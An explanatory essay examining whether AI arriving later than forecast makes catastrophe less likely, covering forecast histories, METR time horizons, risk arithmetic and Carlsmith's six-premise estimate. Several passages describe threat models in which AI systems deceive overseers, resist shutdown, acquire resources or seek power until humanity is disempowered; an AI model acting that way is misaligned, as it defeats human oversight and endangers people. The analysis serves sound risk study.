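# Does AI arriving later than forecast make catastrophe less likely?

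## What is the argument from slow technology to low risk?

Many technologies have arrived later than their promoters promised, and artificial intelligence (AI) has missed a good many dates of its own. Some people conclude that a catastrophe caused by AI is therefore unlikely. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Transformative technologies, the kind that remake whole economies, usually arrive later than people promise.
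2. AI is such a technology.
3. So AI will probably arrive late.
4. So an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

There are many examples of technologies arriving late. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a person can do. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online collection, lists both forecasts. In May 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, a 2012 promise that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. He counted about ten cities, out of the world's 20,000, where that had come true.

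Marcus also disputes premise 2. He thinks the case for AI outdoing the industrial revolution is weak, since AI has so far had less effect than the mobile phone. Someone who agrees with him on this point may well expect little danger from AI, but for a reason unrelated to its late arrival.

### What the words mean

Transformative AI is AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many writers instead use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that can do whatever people can do, or superintelligence, which is a system far better than the best people at nearly every mental task. These terms describe different levels of ability, so a forecast date for one does not apply to the others.

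The arrival date is when AI first has the capabilities that a given danger requires, even if it isn't yet widely used. A timeline is a forecast of that date. It should give probabilities over a range of years, but public discussion often reduces it to a single year. That happened to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and wipes out humanity soon afterwards. Its appendix gave three forecasts of when AI would reach superhuman coding ability. By Marcus's reading, all three gave some probability to a date after 2050, and only one gave 2027 a probability as high as 50%. An arrival in 2032 would therefore be later than the title suggests but consistent with the forecasts in the appendix.

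An AI catastrophe here means human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or a comparable disaster caused by AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists three routes to one: people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, autonomous systems deceiving their overseers and resisting shutdown, and AI improving AI faster than anyone can follow. Prominent researchers give such outcomes high probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%.

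Much of the worry concerns misalignment, an AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained it in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). A capable system makes and carries out plans towards whatever goal it has, such as winning an election or producing paperclips. Human values are very hard to write down, so the goal will probably leave some of them out. Almost any goal is also easier to reach if the system keeps running and acquires more resources. The harm to people would be a side effect. This argument does not assume that the AI is malicious or becomes conscious, and it does not depend on when the AI is built.

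Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could be slow, or it could be fast if AI systems do the research that produces better ones and each round shortens the next. The speed of takeoff is separate from the date AI arrives. AI could arrive in 2060 and take off within weeks, or arrive next year and improve gradually for decades.

### The missing premise

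Steps 1 to 3 contain nothing about danger, so step 4 cannot follow from them alone. Suppose someone believes that AI arriving in 2030 would carry a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, then learns that it will arrive in 2045. She has no reason to change her estimate unless she learns something else from the delay or the delay changes something that affects the risk. The argument therefore needs another premise linking delay to lower risk. There are at least four candidates, and people who make the argument often don't make clear which one they mean.

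- Late often means never. A machine that keeps failing to appear may be impossible, or impossible by the method everyone is using, and each missed date makes that somewhat more probable. Chess is an awkward case for this premise, since the computer champion came 29 years after its deadline, but it came.
- Lateness discredits the people who warn. If they got the date wrong, perhaps they are wrong about the danger as well. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places the fear of AI in a line of failed prophecies that goes back to the years after the First World War. Marc Hyden does something similar with the Mayan calendar in the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?*.
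- People use the extra time. Researchers work out how to control the systems, and governments write rules. Muehlhauser's World Economic Forum article allowed for this: after a few more decades of research the technical problem might look less daunting, or countries might pull together as they did over the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.
- Late technologies arrive gently. Whatever is slow to come may also be slow to improve and to spread, which leaves room to correct mistakes. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, as the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes.

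If lateness is a sign that AI is impossible or that the forecasters are unreliable, it is evidence that the danger was smaller all along, and the delay itself protects nobody. With the premises about preparation and gentle arrival, safety depends on what happens during the wait or at the end of it, and that can go badly. The premises can also conflict, because a government that takes a missed date as proof that the warnings were wrong has little reason to spend the extra years preparing.

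The word "late" hides a further problem, because a technology is only ever late relative to somebody's promise. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that, for the most part, only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic. A reader who stretched their "six months" to somewhere between six and 18 would have done well. A slip of that size satisfies premise 3 and buys a year at most. (Most of the other forecasters erred in the opposite direction, so premise 3 is itself in dispute.)

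### Who argues this way

Hardly anyone writes the argument out in full. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, came close in 2016. He asked fellows of AI's main professional association when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and his article had a subtitle saying that few experts believe AI is a threat to humanity.

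In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the survey had asked about timing, not danger. Russell had taken part and ticked "more than 25 years", which by Etzioni's reasoning put him among the unworried. They wrote that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change. They also cited a survey that did ask about danger, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Etzioni was attacking, had polled the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was bad on balance or worse. More than half also thought it would take over 25 years for human-level AI to become as likely as not. So at least some of the field's leading researchers had long timelines and were seriously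 worried.

A quarter of Etzioni's respondents answered "never", which supports a conclusion of low risk. The larger group's answer supports that conclusion only with an added premise about what will happen in the intervening decades.

Etzioni also makes a more modest version of the argument. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he says AI has a long way to go before people can or should worry about handing the world over to machines. Whether this is good advice about when to start worrying depends on how long the preparations take. Muehlhauser expected them to require several decades of research and coordination. If he was right, a danger 30 years away already needed attention.

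The best-known recent statement of the argument came from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. On 9 August 2025, while many users were complaining about OpenAI's new model GPT-5, he wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". The full post, which the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, mostly argues against the prediction of a rapid takeoff, in which one leading model improves itself, leaves the others behind and becomes a godlike superintelligence. It gives no date for AI's arrival. Sacks instead saw a market in which the leading models scored about the same on tests, companies kept leapfrogging each other, and models were specialising. He expected a balance of power to follow, with many groups of people each commanding their own AI, and he added that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. Axios'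 *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* also took the post to mean that the fear of one model dominating all the rest now looked far-fetched.

This comes nearest to the premise of gentle arrival, though Sacks wrote that the situation could change. He was right to hedge, because the theory he was attacking puts the runaway phase after AI systems have taken over most of the work of AI research, and it predicts a close race before then. The clustering of models in August 2025 showed only that no company had pulled away yet. The clustering also bears on only some of the routes to catastrophe. Sacks welcomed open models that gave customers 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. Such models make a monopoly less likely, but they do little to reduce the risk that someone will use a cheap assistant to make biological weapons. Sacks's view has not changed much since. In September 2026,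 in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI that "this is becoming a panic".

His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan did write about timing. He called the notion of imminent AGI harmful, a distraction and "now effectively proven wrong", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's "The AI doomers feel undeterred" (December 2025), whose opening appears in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. This claim about AGI's timing and the policy effects of expecting it soon leaves open whether AGI would be dangerous when it came.

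The catchiest headline belongs to Gary Marcus. Kokotajlo had lengthened his forecast, and Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, told his readers that they could "rest more easily". What he goes on to infer is that AGI will probably not come this decade, and that American policy and a good part of the economy rest on a fantasy. He does not infer that AI is safe. (The postponement itself proved short-lived. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo's new horizon for superintelligence was 2034, but by November 2026 his group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, according to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*.)

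In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, published in July 2025, Marcus raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction through AI to about 3%, much higher than a month before. He had already thought lesser catastrophes likely. He changed his mind because of the conduct of one company, Elon Musk's xAI, which could not stop its Grok model from producing antisemitic abuse even as Musk planned billions of robots. In the same post he placed Grok a long way from AGI, so his estimate of the danger rose without his timeline getting shorter. He did take some comfort in the time remaining, writing that there was still time to think and to prepare. This is the premise about using the extra time, expressed as a hope.

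Marcus's critique of *AI 2027* contains a calculation that looks like a direct argument from slowness to safety. He supposes that the scenario needs eight independent breakthroughs and gives each a generous 5% chance. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about four in a hundred billion. This is a fair argument that the scenario won't happen as written within a decade, but it doesn't measure the risk from AI, since a catastrophe could come by another route or in another decade. Marcus also mixes two claims here, that a late step pushes back the whole timeline and that a step that never happens makes the scenario fail. Only the second would remove the danger. Marcus himself doesn't rely on the calculation, and later in the piece he says he cannot promise that AGI will not arrive within ten years, and that nobody is prepared for it.

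### The standard reply

Stuart Russell gave the usual answer when MIT Technology Review asked him about the disappointments of 2025. He said the case for concern "isn't about imminence", in an article excerpted by Obsolete. In 2016 he and Dafoe quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument did not require AI to be on the verge of a breakthrough. In 2014 Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted safety work to begin anyway. In a parable from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, retold in TIME's *Stuart Russell*, an advanced alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receives an automatic out-of-office reply.

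The reply works against the bare argument, because if nobody inferred the danger from an early date, a late date cannot refute it. But the parable is weaker than it looks. Its aliens are certain to come, which excludes the sceptic's strongest objection, that late may mean never. Russell and Dafoe address that objection with an example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the prospect of energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years. One case cannot establish how often confident dismissals fail, but it does show that an expert's dismissal can be overturned within a day and that a technology which looked remote can then develop quickly.

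The reply also fits some warnings better than others. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg quotes, put the chance of AI misalignment wrecking ordinary life within a year at perhaps 20%, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. Claims like these depend on AI arriving early and are wrong if it turns out to be decades away, though Russell's general case would still hold.

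People who worry about AI catastrophe also care how soon advanced AI arrives. MIT Technology Review interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, and most of those Obsolete's author spoke to had slightly lengthened their timelines over the previous year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Such relief is consistent with their firm insistence that the danger remains if they believe people can do something useful with the extra years, though the article treats the two as close to a contradiction. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that if AGI were possible at any time in even the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it.

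## Has AI in fact been arriving later than forecast?

The argument that catastrophe is less likely because AI is arriving later than forecast depends on AI actually being late. Checking this requires knowing whose forecast is meant, which capability it covered, and what probability the forecaster gave, because the same arrival date can be early by one forecast and late by another.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six events that people mean when they talk about timelines, from the first AI with a particular ability to the death of everyone. Small changes in wording can shift a forecast by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outdo people at every task was 2047, but the median for machines that could fully automate every occupation was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two answers ought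 to be close. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap of about 70 years to the definition. If such machines arrived in 2080, they would be 33 years late by the first answer and 36 years early by the second.

Most published dates are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come after that date as before it. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see half of her median dates pass before the event happened, so one missed median is weak evidence that her forecasts are too early.

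A forecaster can push her date for AI back without having made a mistake. Suppose she gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036, so that her median is the end of 2031. If 2027 and 2028 pass without AI arriving, the remaining eight years have a 12.5% chance each, and her median moves back a year to the end of 2032.

Lists of failed AI predictions are also lopsided because, until AI arrives, only arrival forecasts that named too early a date can be shown wrong. Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast failed in 1985, but if AI is coming in 2032, nobody can show before then that the researchers' forecast of 2047 was 15 years too late. Forecasts of intermediate steps, such as test scores and company revenues, are fairer evidence because they can be shown wrong in either direction within a year or two.

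### The AI 2027 forecasts

The scenario that people most often call late is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 during the writing but 2028 by the time it came out. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their mode at publication, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail, 2027 can be more likely than any other year even though most of the probability lies after it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, so reality would be slower about four times in five. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that worked on the timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

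After a run of headlines about a delay, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead set out their past median forecasts for AGI in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026). They define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row adds their April 2026 revision, which moved these dates about a year and a half earlier.

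| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

During 2025, Kokotajlo's forecast slipped by roughly two and a half years and that of his co-author, Eli Lifland, by roughly three and a half. These shifts were small compared with the earlier change in Kokotajlo's view, since his 2018 forecasts implied a median of around 2070. Press coverage made the slip look bigger. The Irish Examiner, for example, contrasted the scenario's 2027 with a new date in the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously. Lifland and colleagues objected that several such reports had compared the most likely year in an old forecast with a new model's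 output, and had mistaken figures based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's view.

Lifland's reasons for the later dates included his corrections of errors in the original model and a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) then published a new model, *AI Futures Model*, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

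Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because atypically fast progress in 2025 had seemed quite plausible and didn't appear. It grants a reasonable case for raising the chance of automation by 2033, since a fairly fast trend had held up, but gives more weight to the disappointments. A year's evidence can make an early arrival less likely and an arrival within the decade more likely, which a single median date doesn't show.

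None of the medians in the table from April 2025 onwards has passed, so they can't be scored yet, but the scenario's intermediate steps can. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded these steps in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the predicted score for mid-2025 was 85%, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI could handle was either on schedule or a third behind, depending on whether one compares it with the authors' model or with a graph they originally published, which contained an error.

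The forecasters gave these marks to their own work, and the average depends on what goes into it. A critic quoted in a discussion at Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of the predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. This was a serious objection, since the whole scenario depends on uplift. The reply was that revenue had since overtaken the prediction, which is good evidence that customers find the systems useful but little evidence about research.

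In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the forecasts earlier for an automated coder, meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that new models had kept to the faster of two possible trends in METR's tests. Kokotajlo also made a judgement call. Because he was impressed by one of the new models, Claude Opus 4.6, he cut his estimate of how long a task an automated coder must be able to handle from three years of human work to one.

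By August their dates were slightly sooner again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65%. Some of the rise may come from leaving the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks out of the calculation, including the coding test on which the scenario's forecast had been far off. They also made explicit that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by governments or companies deliberately slowing down would not count against their forecast.

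The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. Five days earlier, METR had published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic was progressing, made with access to internal data. METR's central estimate was about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to three times that rate would not have surprised it, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this at less than 4%. So the forecasters had misjudged how much AI speeds up AI research, much the same issue that had led them to push their dates back the previous December.

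All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of reaching it before 2029.

This revision warrants caution. Its biggest single source was one assessment of one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but put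 the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The spread of these forecasts matters as much as the medians. In November the group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and so the same range that it would arrive later or never. In August Brendan Halstead gave an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after lowering the model's figures because he thought they were overconfident. He would be surprised if it came in 2036, but he had left a 20% chance that it would come after January 2035 or never.

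As of December 2026, AI is not late by the forecasts made when *AI 2027* was published. Kokotajlo's median was then 2028, which is still more than a year away. The forecasters moved their estimates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

### Surveys, benchmarks and mathematics

Large surveys of AI researchers give much later dates, but those dates have moved sharply earlier. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outdo people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, in November 2022. These forecasts can't be tested yet, but researchers evidently came to think the 2022 dates were too late.

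In a newer survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, Todd reports. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

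AI has also exceeded forecasts of its test scores and revenue. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most of his fellow forecasters expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.

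Todd attributes his misses mostly to hedging between two trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend held. Hedging this way is sensible, but it produces forecasts that are too slow whenever an acceleration lasts.

AI fell short of some forecasts. Participants in a survey about 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, and the best model got 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because some forecasts were too high. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now and were right, although these forecasts concern the use of AI more than its abilities.

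Anthropic's very bold forecast that what it calls "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027 will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that the forecast will be clearly false by the middle of that year. The post also criticizes Anthropic for never making its probability clear. Some of Anthropic's statements suggest a probability above 50%, but without a number nobody can tell how much a miss should count against the company's forecasting.

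### METR's time horizons

The best-known running measure of AI's pace is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the leading model's horizon was about an hour. In METR's original data, the leading models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (summarised in METR 2026).

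*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Had the seven-month pace continued from March 2025, the horizon would have been roughly seven hours by November 2026.

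That comparison is rough, because METR changed the tasks in between. Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. In a January 2026 version of the test, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. Uncertainty that large could hide a few months of progress, but it could hardly explain the difference between the recent trend and the old one.

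The measure also shows that a forecast can be judged too soon. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a forecast from early 2026 that put the median horizon at 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between about 15 and 40. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, and the forecast looked far too slow. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original median, as far as results on two different sets of tasks can be compared.

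METR also tested work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely by rewarding success, which works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check whether a line of research is promising in the same way. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

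This gap matters more for some dangers than for others. It is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer system worked, so cyberattack skills should improve along with performance on other checkable tasks. A runaway cycle of AI improving AI may also need research judgement, so it could come later than one would predict from the 3.6-month doubling time.

### Early or late?

| Forecast | Date made | What happened | Early or late |
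|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: machines capable of any work a person can do, within 20 years | 1965 | No such machine by 1985 | Late |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | April 2025 | 74.5% | Late |
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | April 2025 | About $65 billion, by Todd's figures | Early |
| Survey of AI researchers: an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem, about 2054 | December 2024 | A Millennium problem apparently solved in September 2026 | Early, by about 28 years |
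| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 2025 | 40% by the end of 2025 | Early |
| Kokotajlo: even odds of AGI by 2028 | April 2025 | Not yet due | Open |

AI has arrived later than the boldest forecasts predicted and earlier than many cautious ones did. Someone who says that it always comes late is comparing it only with the boldest forecasts, and even those have sometimes been too slow. *AI 2027*, for example, underestimated revenue.

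## What is the difference between delayed risk and reduced risk?

In 2025 forecasters pushed back their estimates of when AI would arrive, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. They may well push them back again. If they did so by a decade or more, the chance of a catastrophe in the next few years would fall, but the danger might only have moved to later years. The argument that slow technology means low risk holds only if at least some of that danger disappears.

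### The arithmetic

Take the future one period at a time, say a decade. Multiply the chance that transformative AI arrives in that decade by the conditional risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if it arrives then. Add up the results for every decade, and the sum is the total risk, the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe:

total risk = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

Here p₁ is the chance that AI arrives in the first period, r₁ is the risk of catastrophe if it does, and so on for later periods. The chances of arrival don't have to add up to 100%, because AI might never arrive.

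Risk by a date is the same sum cut short. Risk by 2040 counts arrivals before 2040 and leaves out the rest. (Strictly, it should also leave out a catastrophe in 2045 caused by AI that arrived in 2038. To keep the numbers simple, the examples here assume that any catastrophe follows soon after arrival.)

Suppose the conditional risk of catastrophe is 10% whenever AI arrives. A forecaster first gives AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, then lowers this to 40% after some disappointing years.

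| | Original forecast | Slower forecast | Slower forecast, with a chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives by 2040 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| AI arrives after 2040 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| AI never arrives | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Risk by 2040 | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Risk after 2040 | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Total risk | 10% | 10% | 8% |

The slower forecast halves the risk of catastrophe by 2040, from 8% to 4%. The forecaster still gives a 10% chance that AI ends in disaster, because the other four percentage points have moved past 2040. In the last column, she also allows a 20% chance that AI never arrives. Only two of the four points then move past 2040, and her total risk falls to 8%.

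When the conditional risk is the same in every period, the total is just the conditional risk times the chance that AI ever arrives, and the dates drop out completely. So a delay can reduce the total in only two ways. It can make it more likely that AI never comes, or it can make AI less dangerous when it does come, for instance because researchers have had longer to learn how to control it. (It could also make AI more dangerous, in which case the total goes up.)

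The risk of catastrophe by a given date is still useful to know. For a 70-year-old who wonders whether AI will kill her, the relevant risk is the one over the next few decades, so the slower forecast is good news. Estimating whether humanity will survive the invention of AI requires the total risk, no matter when a catastrophe might happen.

Estimates of AI risk are confusing when people don't say whether they cover a fixed period or all future time. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines p(doom), the usual shorthand, as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, without specifying a date. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was for extinction within a decade. Someone who gave the same estimate for all future time would be much less worried than he is.

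### Might AI never arrive?

Only the 20% chance that the AI never arrives lowers the total risk in the example, so it needs a justification. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith expects that people will eventually be able to build artificial agents that rival or exceed human abilities, unless a catastrophe, a deliberate choice or something else disrupts scientific progress.

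These exceptions are not equally comforting. If a nuclear war ends technological civilisation first, the risk from AI falls, but only because another catastrophe has already happened. A worldwide decision never to build such systems would actually remove the danger, but only if it held indefinitely, and waiting alone does not produce such a decision.

People who take AI's late arrival as a sign that it will never arrive usually believe that machines smarter than humans can't be built. Carlsmith doubts this because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull and sends signals at no more than a few hundred metres a second, so it is unlikely to be anywhere near the limit of what is possible. This is a good argument that smarter machines are possible in principle, but it is weaker against the view that human engineers can't build them or that they will always cost too much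 to run.

When AI misses a forecast date, the chance that it never arrives should rise, but often by less than one might think. Suppose a forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, an 18% chance of arriving later and a 2% chance of never arriving. If 2040 passes without AI, she rules out the first outcome and rescales the other two to 90% and 10%. Arriving later is still nine times as likely as never arriving, because she would expect to see no AI by 2040 in either case. The chance of never arriving has risen fivefold, but if the risk of catastrophe given AI's arrival is 10% whenever it arrives, the total risk has fallen only from 9.8% to 9%.

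A forecaster needs evidence that distinguishes AI arriving later from AI never arriving before changing their relative probabilities. If companies kept spending more on computing power but their models stopped improving, that would suggest an obstacle, though a new method might get around it. Progress that continues more slowly than forecast suggests a later arrival. By this test, the case for moving probability to "never" is currently weak, because the length of task AI can handle in METR's tests has been growing faster than its earlier trend.

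The worked example also has a small flaw. It raises the chance of "never" from 0% to 20%, but a missed date can't raise a probability of exactly zero, because rescaling zero gives zero. Making that change means admitting that the original zero was a mistake.

Experts leave some room for AGI never arriving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its panel from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expects it by 2050. The remaining 20% includes AGI never arriving, but also AGI arriving after 2100 and AGI that exists but costs more than five times as much as human labour, which the survey's definition excludes. So the median expert could be putting at most about 20% on never. With a constant conditional risk of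 10%, that would at best bring the total risk down to 8%, as in the last column of the table.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimates timing separately from danger, which makes the effect of a delay easy to see. He breaks the prediction of a catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people.

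| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
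| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Only premise 1 concerns when the systems can be built. The other five multiply to 7.9%, which is the risk by 2070 if the systems become feasible by then.

If a reader thinks feasibility by 2070 is half as likely, 32.5% instead of 65%, the risk by 2070 drops to 2.6%. The risk given feasibility is still 7.9%, because nothing about the systems or the people building them has changed. If the systems are certain to become feasible eventually, and are as dangerous then as Carlsmith thinks they would be before 2070, the total risk is 7.9% on either timeline.

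Carlsmith notes that his figures are for 2070 in particular, and that they would be higher for later dates or if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems get built. We can roughly estimate the second effect by assuming that premises 1 and 2 are both true, so that somebody very probably builds the systems. The probabilities of the remaining four premises multiply to 9.9%.

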